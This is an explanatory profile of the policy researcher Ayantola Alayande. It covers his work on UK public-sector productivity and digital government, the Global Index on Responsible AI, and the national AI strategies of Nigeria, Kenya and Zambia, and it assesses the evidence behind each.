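# Ayantola Alayande's work on digital government and on AI governance in Africa

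## Who is Ayantola Alayande, and what has he worked on?

Ayantola Alayande is a Nigerian policy researcher who studies how governments use digital technology and how African countries govern artificial intelligence (AI). He is a research student at the University of Oxford's Department of International Development and has worked on AI policy with African research organisations since 2023. He also studied productivity and digital change in the British public sector as a research assistant at the University of Cambridge. He has co-written nearly all of his publications with colleagues.

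Ayantola Alayande has worked on the problem of state capacity in AI governance, both in Britain, where government departments are old and well staffed, and in Africa, where many governments are writing their first AI policies. AI governance means the laws, policies and public bodies through which societies steer the making and use of AI. Governments write the rules and also buy and run AI systems themselves. How well they do either depends on state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out its decisions through its staff, money, data and institutions. A ministry can publish an AI strategy and still lack the engineers to inspect a supplier's software, or the budget to pay a regulator.

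### Career

Alayande studied Classics at the University of Ibadan in Nigeria, according to *Ayantola Alayande*, a staff profile from the Global Center on AI Governance. He then took two master's degrees, one in public finance and development at the KDI School in South Korea and one in Africa and international development at the University of Edinburgh. In a more recent University of Oxford profile, also titled *Ayantola Alayande*, he writes that he held a Mastercard Foundation scholarship at Edinburgh and won his class's prizes for overall performance and for the dissertation.

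He then joined Kantar UK, a market research company, as a research executive in its Africa Insights division. He has also consulted for Dataphyte, a Nigerian media research and data analysis organisation, and continued to do so after leaving Kantar; an older University of Cambridge profile lists him as Dataphyte's consultant lead for civic technologies.

He joined the Bennett Institute for Public Policy at Cambridge as a research assistant on a project about digital government in Britain and other countries. That post has ended, and the institute's profile of him is now headed "Alumni", although the Global Center's staff profile still listed him at Cambridge in September 2025.

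Alayande's African work overlapped with his job at Cambridge. He was first a research fellow at Research ICT Africa, a digital policy think tank in Cape Town, and then a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance. His projects there have included the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, a non-binding framework for the union's 55 member states. At Oxford, the Clarendon Fund and Trinity College pay for his research on digital sovereignty and international cooperation.

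Alayande is probably still at the Global Center on AI Governance, though there is less evidence from after the summer of 2026. On his Oxford profile, which was online by December 2025, he describes himself as a current researcher at the Center. The Center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists him among the team members whom the University of Cape Town appointed as honorary lecturers. He is also the third author of two Center publications from July and August 2026. He was probably still on the staff when they came out, but publications can appear some months after an author leaves a job.

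### Main publications

In order of date, the main works are these:

- 2023: *A New Research Agenda for African Generative AI*, a comment in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour*, with Rachel Adams and others. It concerns AI systems that produce text, images and other content.
- 2024: *Productivity and Industrial Policy by Design*, an article in the *International Productivity Monitor*, with the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle. Industrial policy is a state's deliberate support for chosen industries.
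- March 2025: *Emerging Technology Policies and Democracy in Africa*, a report with Samuel Segun and Leah Junck on South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Zambia.
- April 2025: *Unlocking the Potential of Generative AI for Development in LMICs*, with Fola Adeleke, Junck and others. The abbreviation stands for low- and middle-income countries.
- April 2025: *African Countries Are Racing to Create AI Strategies*, an essay with Selamawit Engida Abdella on whether governments are writing these documents too early.
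- July 2025: *Training Playbook for Data Protection Authorities*, with Abdella, Adeleke and others, a pilot for South Africa's Information Regulator.
- December 2025: *AI at the Frontier of the New Industrial Policy Turn*, an essay in two parts on how Africa should respond, and the only work here that he wrote alone.
- July and August 2026: the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI and its methodology, with Adams, Adeleke and others.

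At Cambridge, Alayande studied public-sector productivity, meaning what public services produce relative to the staff, money and other resources they use, and what digital tools can add to it. At the Center, he studies which AI policies African governments adopt and whether they can carry them out. He has written about industrial policy in both roles, first with Coyle and then on his own, with a focus on Africa.

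Alayande's article with Coyle appeared in a specialist journal. Most of his texts on Africa are essays, reports and training material that the Center published itself, without journal peer review, although the Index report had outside reviewers.

### The Global Center and the African Observatory

Rachel Adams and Fola Adeleke founded the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa in early 2024. Its stated mission, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), is to reduce the global inequalities that AI makes worse. It had a team of 13 in 2025/2026 and a network of more than 150 outside researchers. The staff do research, advise governments, teach, and counsel start-ups on regulation.

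The African Observatory on Responsible AI is the Center's research and policy programme for the continent. The Center uses "responsible AI" to mean AI designed, used and governed in ways that respect human rights and protect people from harm. Much of the Observatory's work is teaching. In 2024 it started a 12-week course on AI ethics and policy with the University of Cape Town, for 20 participants, and a one-week course on AI and human rights with the University of Pretoria, for 50 participants from 20 African countries. More than 1,000 people registered for a free online course that followed.

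The Observatory also works directly for governments and international bodies. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, appointed the Observatory's team to assess how ready nine countries in southern and eastern Africa were to govern AI ethically. The team had finished four of these assessments by the first annual report, and those for Kenya and South Africa were already public. The Center also wrote a set of questions on AI for a national survey of South African attitudes. Interviewers put these questions to 3,095 people, and the Center concluded that about two-thirds of South Africans have a very limited grasp of what AI means.

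Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office fund both the Observatory and the Index. The Center's other funders include the Gates Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Luminate, the German development agency GIZ and South Africa's science department.

Technology companies also commission work from the Center. Meta paid for a report on aligning AI rules across Africa, the Middle East and Turkey, and Meta's director of privacy policy for that region sits on the Center's advisory board. Google commissioned a series of projects on data protection and AI regulation, including a training toolkit and playbook for African data protection authorities. Alayande is an author of the playbook's South African pilot. None of this shows that either company shaped the findings. Still, the Center is using Google's money to train regulators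 who oversee Google, which is a reason to read its advice on data protection with care.

### How the Global Index works

The Global Index on Responsible AI scores countries out of 100 on what they have done to make AI respect human rights. The first edition, published on 19 June 2024, covered 138 countries (Global Center on AI Governance, *AI Governance Fails to Deliver*, 2024).

IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia's Results* (2024) describes the index's design. IDFI is a Georgian research organisation that coordinated the work in 12 countries of Eastern Europe and Central Asia. The first edition had 19 topics, such as gender equality and labour protections, in three dimensions: human rights, governance and capacities. For each topic, the researchers looked for evidence under three pillars: government frameworks, such as laws and strategies; government actions, meaning what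 the state does in practice; and initiatives by non-state actors, mostly universities and civil society groups.

Georgia scored 28.30 for frameworks, 7.93 for government actions and 16.69 for non-state actors. Its total was 17.83, which put it in 60th place. These scores fit a weighting of 40 per cent each for frameworks and government actions and 20 per cent for non-state actors. Georgia had no national AI policy. Its framework score rested on documents such as a central bank order on the risks of statistical and AI models, which applies only to finance, and an article of the data protection law that lets people contest automated decisions but doesn't mention AI. A country can therefore score points for rules it wrote for other purposes, which is sensible because those rules do bind some uses of AI.

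Researchers in each country supplied the evidence by filling in questionnaires. IDRC's *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections* puts their number at about 160. A regional partner approved or rejected each questionnaire against common guidelines, and a second set of reviewers then checked the answers and returned comments. LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024) describes this procedure from the perspective of a Sri Lankan partner that supervised research in 15 countries. The Index team also adjusted the raw results with World Bank and Freedom House data on factors such as the rule of law, corruption and freedom of expression, to account for state capacity, because the same law may achieve less where the state is weak.

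IDFI expected a new edition every year until 2030, but the second took two years. The Center released it in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. Most of its parts differ from the first edition.

| | First edition (2024) | Second edition (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 138 | 135 |
| Period of the evidence | November 2021 to November 2023 | November 2023 to September 2025 |
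| Content | 19 topics | 38 indicators |
| Dimensions | Human rights; governance; capacities | Inclusion and diversity; ethics and sustainability; labour and skills; trust and safety; AI use in public service |
| Pillars | Government frameworks; government actions; non-state actors | AI policy; civil society engagement; enabling conditions |
| Use of outside statistics | To adjust the scores | As a pillar of their own |

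Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* that the new structure merges the two older government pillars into an AI policy pillar with 17 indicators, including children's rights and public procurement. The main report, *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), lists what researchers recorded about each policy: whether it is binding, whether it covers the whole economy or one sector, whether the government consulted anyone, and whether it has a body, plan, budget and monitoring for implementation. Where a country has no policy on a topic, a government programme can still earn credit. Civil society engagement has five indicators, one for each dimension. The 15 enabling conditions range from the price of devices to the rule of law and come from existing statistics.

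The last of the 38 indicators is a score penalty for governments that have deployed AI systems with unacceptable risks, such as some kinds of surveillance. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that researchers found credible evidence of government misuse in 35 of the 135 countries.

The Center recruited for this edition through an open call, which drew over 1,000 applicants, and hired one local expert per country. The experts produced more than 68,000 data points, according to the published count. The Center had reported more than 100,000 in its annual report.

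Alayande helped build this second edition. He is an author of both the report and the methodology, and he is also listed, without a specific task, among the many people who gathered, checked or analysed the data. There is no similar evidence that he worked on the first edition, since the Center's announcement names no researchers and the accounts by IDFI and LIRNEasia do not mention him. When Alayande and his colleagues cite the 2026 results to support an argument about African policy, they are therefore citing their own measurements.

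The scores have limits that matter for such arguments. Adams and colleagues restrict the Index to national governance, so it doesn't cover particular AI systems or the conduct of AI companies. A country with a high score may still have AI systems that are unsafe or unfair. The policy pillar depends on what researchers can find, so a government that publishes little may appear to have done less than it has. LIRNEasia lists data availability and cultural and political bias among the constraints on any index.

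The Index's indicators, such as a budget line or an oversight body, are much better evidence than a policy's text that a government has begun to carry out the policy, but they do not show whether anyone harmed by an AI system obtained redress. Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, therefore claims too much when he writes in a foreword to the report that the Index tests whether promised protections reach the people most exposed to harm.

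A low score also does not show whether a government is indifferent or cannot afford to act. Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme warns in another foreword against mistaking poor implementation for a lack of ambition, since governments often lack money, infrastructure and technical skill. The enabling conditions make the two cases harder to tell apart, because cheaper devices or a larger share of low-carbon energy will raise a country's total even if its AI policy does not change.

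Totals from the two editions are a poor guide to progress because the pillars that make them up changed. To track change over time, the Center instead compares the average number of topics that national policies cover, which rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in the countries it classes as the Global South.

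## What does his British research say governments need to gain from digital tools?

Alayande's British research also begins with a problem of measurement. As a research assistant at the Bennett Institute, he co-wrote a working paper on public-sector productivity, a post summarising it and an article on industrial policy, all published in 2024. In the paper and the post, he and his colleagues argue that digital tools raise productivity only where a government also trains its staff, changes how they work, agrees rules for sharing data and keeps enough expertise in-house to manage its suppliers. Even then, the gains take time. The article makes a related case for expertise and steady policy across the economy. All of this research concerns Britain and contains no evidence about countries where the state finds it harder to carry out its policies, as many African states do.

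### The case against savings alone

In 2023 Jeremy Hunt, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced a review of public-sector productivity. His spring budget of 2024 added a "productivity drive" meant to save more than £20 billion a year. In *Public Sector Productivity Review*, Jörden, Hampton and Alayande (2024) object to treating productivity as a matter of savings. They argue that a government that looks only at costs risks worse services, trouble keeping staff and missed chances to innovate. Their main example is the Gershon efficiency review of 2003–04. The government followed its advice to move the Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's statistics agency, from London to Newport in Wales. Many staff refused to relocate, and the agency lost their skills.

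In *Redefining public sector productivity*, Alayande and Hampton (2024) go further, writing that the benefits of cost-cutting have reached their limit. The longer paper is more mixed. Jörden and colleagues concede there that cost-cutting raised productivity in the short term. They also report that, excluding the pandemic year of 2020, productivity grew faster under the Conservative-led governments after 2010 than under Labour, although quality improvements mattered more in the Labour years. The Newport move is good evidence that a badly chosen saving can do lasting damage, but it doesn't show that cost-cutting usually fails.

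### From spending to social outcomes

Jörden and colleagues take their model of public services from the economist Bart van Ark. A government buys inputs, such as teachers and classrooms, to produce outputs, such as lessons or exam passes. The outputs should lead to outcomes that society wants, such as better jobs for former pupils. Van Ark has a term for performance at each step. Budget efficiency is how cheaply the government buys its inputs, organisational productivity is how much output it gets from them, and effectiveness is how far the output brings about the outcome. A savings drive targets spending on inputs, so it can look successful while lessons get worse.

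Alayande and Hampton give four reasons why public-sector productivity is hard to measure:

- Many services exist to prevent things. If statisticians counted only the fires that a fire service attended, a service that neglected prevention would look more productive. The ONS therefore also counts staff hours spent on prevention.
- Outcomes have many causes. The police, for example, get less done when the health service fails to treat people with mental illness or the courts leave cases unresolved.
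- Public services usually have no price at the point of use. In a competitive market, a higher price is a sign of better quality, and statisticians need some substitute for it.
- The data often do not exist, arrive late or lack detail.

The ONS calculates productivity by dividing output by inputs. Where it cannot count output, it assumes that output grew as much as inputs did, so measured productivity growth is always zero. Alayande and Hampton reported in 2024 that Britain still used this method for 40 per cent of public services by spending.

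That share has hardly changed. The latest annual figures, published in March 2026 in the ONS's *Public service productivity* (2026), run to 2023. The ONS measured 61.9 per cent of output directly in that year, which leaves about 38 per cent on the old assumption. Measurement has improved in some services, partly because of the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity*, which ended in March 2025. The ONS now counts just over half of police output directly, mainly through criminal investigations. It still sets output equal to inputs for defence and immigration.

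An invented example shows how much the method matters. Suppose that a benefits office spends 10 per cent more than last year, at unchanged prices. It handles 5 per cent more cases, and the quality of its decisions improves by 8 per cent on some agreed measure. With last year at 100, three methods give three answers:

| Method | Output | Inputs | Change in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output set equal to inputs | 110 | 110 | 0% |
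| Simple count of cases | 105 | 110 | about −4.5% |
| Count adjusted for quality (105 × 1.08) | 113.4 | 110 | about +3.1% |

The same office has stood still, declined or improved, depending on the method. Adjusting for quality is the best of the three in principle, but the result depends on how quality is measured. Here, the gain would become a loss if quality improved by less than about 4.8 per cent.

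Differences of this size occur in the official statistics too. In 2023, spending on courts, prisons, probation and fire services rose by 4.9 per cent after inflation, and their activity rose by 2.9 per cent. Productivity would have fallen by about 2 per cent on a simple count of activity. The ONS also took account of longer court delays and more reoffending, and estimated a fall of 9.1 per cent.

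### What digital projects need

British governments have a poor record with large computer projects. The best-known failure is the National Programme for IT in the health service. Tony Blair's government launched it in 2002 with a budget of around £6 billion, and the Conservative–Liberal Democrat coalition cancelled it in 2011. Jörden and colleagues contrast it with ResilienceDirect, a project they consider a success.

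The Cabinet Office introduced ResilienceDirect in 2014 as a secure online platform where the emergency services and other public bodies share information before, during and after an emergency. Inquiries into emergencies before and after that date, such as the 2005 London bombings and the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, have repeatedly found that these bodies co-ordinated badly. Earlier research cited by Jörden and colleagues found that such systems work best when they are easy to use, when staff already use them in their daily work and when all partners share information equally. The platform also has to adapt as users' needs change, as they did in the pandemic. Jörden and colleagues conclude that ResilienceDirect shows how a digital platform can markedly improve a public service, but they give no figures for response times or costs. Regions differed widely in how they used the platform, so comparing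 heavy and light users might have provided some.

The other lessons concern what a government must do besides buying the technology. One is to expect a delay. An organisation that adopts a new system first has to spend money on training, usable data and new ways of working. Its costs rise before its output does, so measured productivity dips, and it recovers only if those investments succeed. Economists call this the productivity J-curve. A minister who demands savings within a year may therefore cancel a sound project. But officials could also use the J-curve to excuse a bad project, since failing and promising projects can look alike at the bottom of the dip. Jörden and colleagues offer no test for telling them apart. A department would need early signs of progress, such as falling error rates or staff choosing to use the system.

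Alayande and his co-authors think skills and organisation matter as much as money. Departments lack software engineers and data scientists, and managers may have to redesign procedures and let junior staff make more decisions. The authors want an "agile workforce", meaning staff who are free to try solutions and learn from the results. They are wary of adopting bonus schemes from business, because bonuses reward what is easy to count and many public servants care more about the work itself. Most management research comes from private firms, as they acknowledge, so the case for agile working in government is plausible but thinly supported.

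Public bodies also need a common policy on who may collect, see and share data. In South Wales, researchers found that linking police and health records improved the chances of preventing domestic violence. Transport for London publishes its data for app developers to use. The consultancy Deloitte estimated that this was worth up to £130 million a year to the city's economy. Publishing timetables raises few of the privacy problems that hold up the sharing of medical or police records.

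The last warning is that a department that outsources its IT may lose the staff who could judge a contractor's work, and then depend on contractors even more. The argument is convincing, but the paper's evidence for it is indirect. Jörden and colleagues note that outsourcing accounted for almost 32 per cent of British public spending in 2017, slightly above the average for rich countries, but this figure covers services of every kind. Their main case is the 2018 collapse of Carillion, a construction and facilities company.

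The paper leaves these conditions open to question. Its subtitle is "Fifteen questions", and eight of them concern digital change, including its long-term effect on productivity and when the savings from outsourcing run out.

### Industrial policy and government expertise

Coyle and Alayande (2024), in *Productivity and Industrial Policy by Design*, examine government capability on a larger scale. Since 1979 most British governments have professed to leave industry to the market, yet they have gone on supporting particular sectors. Coyle and Alayande call this industrial policy "by accident", because ministers used its usual tools without a strategy to connect them. They study three sectors:

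- **Life sciences** had stable rules, including a regulator for embryo research from 1991, and growing public funds. The Medical Research Council's share of research council spending rose from 16 per cent in 2004 to 24 per cent in 2015.
- **Financial services** had unstable rules, with a major reorganisation of the regulators about once a decade. But the state also paid for transport links to London's financial districts, including £3.5 billion for an extension of the Jubilee Line.
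- **The creative industries** had the least consistent support. In 1982 the BBC commissioned a home computer to go with a television series, which helped to create both the British games industry and the chip designer ARM. Later governments cut arts funding, and in 2009 the competition authority blocked a joint streaming service that British broadcasters had planned, which left the market open to Netflix.

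Coyle and Alayande argue that a deliberate policy would have raised productivity in two ways. Firms would have invested more if they could have predicted taxes and regulation. Co-ordination between departments would also have made each measure more useful. For example, money for medical research achieves less when laboratories cannot find technicians.

The article also describes how the state lost the ability to do this. In 1988 Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the trade department divisions that dealt with particular industries. Officials lost contact with firms, and with it much of their knowledge. Ministers then published industrial strategies in 2009, 2012 and 2017, none of which lasted. Boris Johnson's government scrapped the last one, although it came from his own party. A government can therefore lose expertise through reorganisation as well as outsourcing. If the J-curve is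 right, frequent policy changes are especially harmful to digital projects, because a new minister may arrive during the dip.

Coyle and Alayande say that how much a better policy would have achieved is speculative. Their own figures also complicate the argument, because finance did almost as well as pharmaceuticals despite its unstable regulation. Between 2000 and 2020, output per hour rose by 50 per cent in finance and 53 per cent in pharmaceuticals, against 19 per cent in the whole economy. Coyle and Alayande suggest that other support, such as the transport links, may explain finance's growth. They also chose three successful sectors and did not compare them with any that failed. Their case that Britain had an industrial policy all along is more convincing than their case that a planned one would have worked better.

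The present Labour government has since included all three sectors among the eight priorities in its consultation on a new industrial strategy, according to the UK government's *Industrial policies new evidence for the UK*. Earlier strategies named similar sectors, so the list gives little indication of whether departments will now co-ordinate their policies.

### Later evidence on AI

Alayande and Hampton do not mention AI in their post. The longer paper mentions it once, as a technology whose complexity and high fixed costs slow its adoption. Trials of AI in British government have since given some evidence on whether the same conditions apply.

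The largest trial took place in late 2024, when 20,000 officials received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, according to the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day (Werner, 2025, *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains*).

A closer evaluation by one participating department, the Department for Business and Trade, found weaker results. Its *Microsoft 365 Copilot pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences over three months. Most users saved some time, chiefly on written work, but some other tasks took longer, and the evaluators found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity (quoted in Civil Service World's *Copilot*, 2025). Staff made presentation slides about seven minutes faster, but the quality was worse and they then had to correct them (Computing,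 *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*).

This fits van Ark's model well, since saving time does not by itself make a service better or cheaper. But it is weak evidence against AI. About 70 per cent of the participants were volunteers, and the Department for Business and Trade's trial had no comparison group. Three months is also too short to test the J-curve, and a trial of a 2024 assistant is a poor guide to what 2026 tools can do.

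*Measuring up* (Parker, 2026) describes a wider review by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI. The review found mixed results and the same faults in many studies. Researchers relied on people's guesses about their own time, left out the lifetime cost of the technology and rarely followed up a pilot. The institute's small study of social workers is directly relevant to the need for organisational change. They thought that automatic transcription could free time for the families they work with, but some managers suggested using that time to give them more cases. The software could therefore improve the service or wear out the staff, depending on what managers decide. Social workers also differed greatly in how long they spent checking the transcripts, which affects the time saved and the risk of error.

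Hoskins (2025), in *An Old Challenge in the New Era*, reaches conclusions close to those of Jörden and colleagues. He argues that the main obstacle to gains from AI is that public bodies lack capability, including the ability to manage suppliers. He also warns that speeding up one stage of a service can slow down the next. For example, if AI drafts police witness statements quickly but inaccurately, prosecutors and courts have to spend longer checking them. His agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he wrote for the same institute that published the fifteen-questions paper, thanks Jörden and Coyle for their comments, and built his framework from existing literature and case studies. *AI can unlock productivity in public services* (ai@cam, 2025) reports that the Bennett Institute's own workshops also found organising and linking data to be central to adopting AI. None of these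 studies measures whether departments that kept their IT staff gained more from AI than those that outsourced.

National statistics cannot yet settle the matter either. In November 2026 the ONS estimated that public-service productivity had grown by 0.3 per cent in the year to June, and that in 2025 it was still 2.9 per cent below its 2019 level. These early estimates include no changes in quality after 2023, so they would not capture the benefit of an AI system that made services better without making them faster. For some services, including defence, the ONS also sets output equal to inputs. If the defence ministry used AI to do the same work with less money, the statistics would show lower output and unchanged productivity.

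## Are African governments ready for the AI strategies they are writing?

In his work on Africa, Alayande studies governments with far less money and infrastructure than Britain's. Many are writing national AI strategies, which set goals for developing, using and regulating AI but usually lack the force of law. He and his co-authors argue that these governments make policies faster than they can carry them out. Later evidence largely supports this argument, but it gives less support to one he made with Selamawit Engida Abdella in 2025, that governments may be writing AI strategies too early.

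### Policies in five countries

*Emerging technology policies and democracy in Africa* (Alayande, Segun and Junck, 2025) reviews the technology policies of South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Zambia. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published it in March 2025 with support from the Danish embassy in Washington. South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria have some of the continent's strongest digital economies, while Ghana and Zambia are well behind them.

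For each country, the authors reviewed the laws on data protection and cybersecurity, then the policies on internet connectivity, AI and digital public infrastructure. Digital public infrastructure means shared digital systems, such as identity registers and payment platforms, on which many services run. They then listed each country's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats.

All five governments were keen on new technology, and each had a digital economy strategy before it turned to AI. Nigeria, South Africa and Ghana had fairly robust policies. Kenya's were mostly drafts, and Zambia had few that dealt with particular technologies. But the authors found that the policies often overlapped, that governments lacked the capacity to implement them, and that poor infrastructure and low digital literacy held the policies back further. Women, rural people and poor urban communities benefited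 least.

Ghana is an example of stalled policy. By the time of the study, it had not revised its 2012 broadband plan and was the only one of the five countries without a 5G network. It had drafted an AI strategy by 2022 but had not adopted it.

Alayande and colleagues also use scores from the first edition of the Global Center's Index. Kenya scored 8.79 out of 100 and ranked ninth in Africa. The Kenyan government's actions scored 4.68, compared with 17.67 for non-state actors.

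Reviewing policy documents is a good way to find out what governments have promised, but a weaker way to find out what they have done. A list of strengths and weaknesses also doesn't show which weakness matters most. The study's evidence on implementation is therefore best where it compares a specific promise with its result, as it does several times for Nigeria.

### Nigeria's foundations

The paper rates Nigeria's policies on new technology as the most comprehensive of the five countries'. Nigeria is therefore a good test of how much policies can achieve when a government's infrastructure is weak.

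Nigeria's main piece of digital public infrastructure is the National Identification Number, which links a person's records and biometric data in one database. About 105 million people had a number, roughly half the population. Human rights groups warn that the state could use the system for surveillance, and that refugees, displaced people and people in remote areas may lose access to government programmes that require a number. An AI system that relied on this database would also miss these people.

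In 2019 Nigeria adopted a policy on cloud computing, which means renting computing power and storage over the internet. The policy aimed to raise the use of cloud services by at least 30 per cent among federal bodies and the smaller firms that provide them with digital services, and it also set targets for investment. All the targets were due in 2024, but Alayande and colleagues found that the government had published no evaluation, so the public cannot tell whether the policy succeeded.

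Other targets looked unrealistic from the start. In July 2023 the government's information technology agency set a goal of 95 per cent digital literacy by 2030, although fewer than half of Nigerians used the internet. Broadband reached about 42 per cent of the population in January 2024. Power stations with a capacity of 12,500 megawatts supplied only about 4,000 on average, in a country of more than 220 million people. Enforcement was weak, and some Nigerians did not know that the relevant laws or regulators existed.

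Alayande and colleagues recommend faster work on broadband with private companies, more teaching of digital skills, tax credits and grants for start-ups, and campaigns to tell citizens about their rights. They also want a task force to follow technology trends and propose changes to the law. They describe stronger enforcement as perhaps the biggest opportunity. These proposals are sensible, but they don't include costs or an order of work, which a government short of money would need. The task force would also help little if regulators cannot apply the laws they already have.

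### Nigeria's AI strategy, from draft to final text

Nigeria's communications ministry started work on its AI strategy in April 2024 with a four-day workshop for about 120 experts. It published a draft that August. The Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024) sets out a vision of Nigeria as a global leader in using AI responsibly. The draft has five pillars:

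- basic AI infrastructure
- a "world-class" AI ecosystem
- the adoption of AI across the economy
- responsible AI development
- a framework for governing AI

The ministry acknowledges illiteracy, limited broadband and poor physical infrastructure as constraints. It and its critics agree that the country's foundations are weak, but differ over whether a national AI strategy is a good way to strengthen them.

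Nigeria's government launched its National AI Strategy at an event in Lagos in April 2025 (Ozibo, 2025, *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity*). It published the final text only on 19 September, as a "living document" that it can revise (Digital Policy Alert, 2025, *Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy released National Artificial Intelligence*).

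The final strategy covers 2025 to 2029 and keeps the draft's five pillars. According to the OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), the government wants at least 70 per cent of workers aged 16 to 35 to have AI skills and aims to cut unemployment by five percentage points. It also plans a group of ethics experts, an independent AI regulator and a national framework for managing AI risks. It admits that Nigeria spends only about 0.2 per cent of GDP on public research and development, against a global average of 2.2 per cent.

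The consultation after the workshop lasted until January 2025 but seems to have changed the plan little. The final text, the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of the government's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR), has dozens of web references with an access date of 13 June 2024, two months before the draft came out.

Alayande does not appear to have published any commentary on the final text. The Global Center on AI Governance lists its staff's publications up to February 2026, and none of his are about the strategy. The strategy's list of about 150 contributors includes Fola Adeleke, the Center's co-founder, but not Alayande. His closest published assessment is the 2026 edition of the Index, which he co-wrote and which gives Nigeria a high score.

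### What Nigeria has done since

In April 2026 Nigeria's government published its own account of progress, NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story Ecosystem Compilation*. It reports that AI skills programmes had reached more than 700,000 people, investors had committed over $1.85 billion, and the country had more than 120 active AI start-ups. Nigeria had also launched N-ATLAS, a government-backed language model.

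These figures are less impressive on closer inspection. Microsoft's training programme accounts for half of the people reached. The government's main programme has trained 135,000 people, 4.5 per cent of its goal of three million, and also teaches subjects such as cybersecurity and general software engineering. More than $1.6 billion of the investment is for data centres, which will need reliable electricity. One planned campus near Lagos has a capacity of 100 megawatts, equal to 2.5 per cent of the country's average supply in 2024.

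The compilation does not show how much of this the strategy caused. Bosun Tijani, the communications minister, warns in the foreword against attributing every activity to the strategy, and Olubayo Adekanmbi repeats the warning in the preface. Adekanmbi led the work on the content and also runs Data Science Nigeria, which delivered two of the training programmes counted. Most of the figures are inputs and outputs, in the terms of Alayande's British research. The headline results do not cover unemployment, an outcome for which the strategy has a target.

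According to Balogun in the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, a report on African AI policy found Nigeria strong on implementation but short of committed funding. The OECD's entry lists an evaluation as planned but not yet done. The evaluation will improve on the cloud policy's record only if the government publishes the result.

The strategy's legal position is also unsettled. In March 2026, almost a year after the launch in Lagos, Tech Economy's *Tijani* (2026) reported that the strategy was ready for rollout but that the government still expected final approval from the National Assembly. *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026) describes the strategy as non-binding and reports that Nigeria had no AI law as of July 2026. Bills to create an AI commission and an AI regulator were still before parliament, and the government had not yet set up the group of ethics experts.

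### The objections to Kenya's and Zambia's strategies

The Global Center on AI Governance published Abdella and Alayande's essay in April 2025, two weeks before the Lagos launch. They examine the AI strategies of Zambia (November 2024) and Kenya (March 2025).

They praise both governments for first assessing their country's strengths and weaknesses and for consulting widely. They also credit Kenya with some time-bound proposals, such as AI hubs in its special economic zones, whereas other countries had offered stock ideas like "establishing an AI fund".

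Their main objections are these:

- **The timetable is too short.** Zambia planned to carry out its strategy in two years, starting with the first 100 days. Reliable power and rural internet access alone will take much longer.
- **Enforcement is doubtful.** Both governments want AI in health care and education, where mistakes can do serious harm. Abdella and Alayande ask how they will enforce new rules when they have struggled to enforce their data protection laws.
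- **The benefits have no clear route to the public.** Most African strategies promise inclusion without committing to a way of sharing the gains.
- **Outsiders may set the priorities.** The Tony Blair Institute gave Zambia technical help, and Finland and an American aid programme also contributed. Governments that badly need investment may also give way on ethics.
- **Consultation reaches few people.** A small, well-informed elite takes part in most of it.

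They also think that the strategies pay too little attention to AI's energy use and to skills such as critical oversight, and that Kenya does not define its role in global AI governance. The last criticism is the least convincing, because a government can play a part abroad that its strategy does not describe. Kenya appointed a special envoy on technology in 2024 and was the only African founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as Opoku points out in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*.

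The essay's broadest argument is that many governments are adding AI plans to earlier digital plans that they never carried out. Abdella and Alayande fear that the push to put AI into every sector will crowd out other useful technologies, and that the world's attention may later move on from AI. They propose that governments regulate specific AI problems, such as data governance, liability and risk, and otherwise treat AI as one part of a wider technology strategy tied to the national development plan.

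Most of their objections do not show that the strategies came too early. A government could address those about sharing benefits, energy use or oversight skills by writing a better strategy. Only the objections about timetables, enforcement and unfinished digital plans concern timing. The essay also offers no evidence, such as changes in budgets, that AI has taken money or staff from other technologies.

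The essay is also in some tension with the Atlantic Council study, published a month earlier, in which Alayande and his co-authors advised Nigeria to use its new strategy to become Africa's leader in AI. The two positions are compatible if Nigeria is more ready than Zambia, but Alayande has not said how a government could tell whether it is ready.

### What the newer scores show

The 2026 Index helps somewhat with that question. In the first edition, Nigeria ranked tenth in Africa and 80th in the world. TechCabal's *Nigeria becomes Africa’s highest-ranked country for Responsible AI* reports that it now ranks 38th in the world, with a score of 45.93, and has overtaken Egypt and Kenya to lead the continent. Financial Nigeria reports that six of the 39 African countries in the Index scored above the global average: Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco. That average is about 35, according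 to 360 Mozambique.

| Country | 2024 edition (138 countries) | 2026 edition (135 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 80th; tenth in Africa | 45.93; 38th; first in Africa |
| Kenya | 8.79; ninth in Africa | above the global average |
| South Africa | not given here | 29.68; 77th |
| Zambia | 92nd | 29.12 |

Some news outlets, including 360 Mozambique, rank South Africa second in Africa. That cannot be right if five countries besides Nigeria scored above 35.

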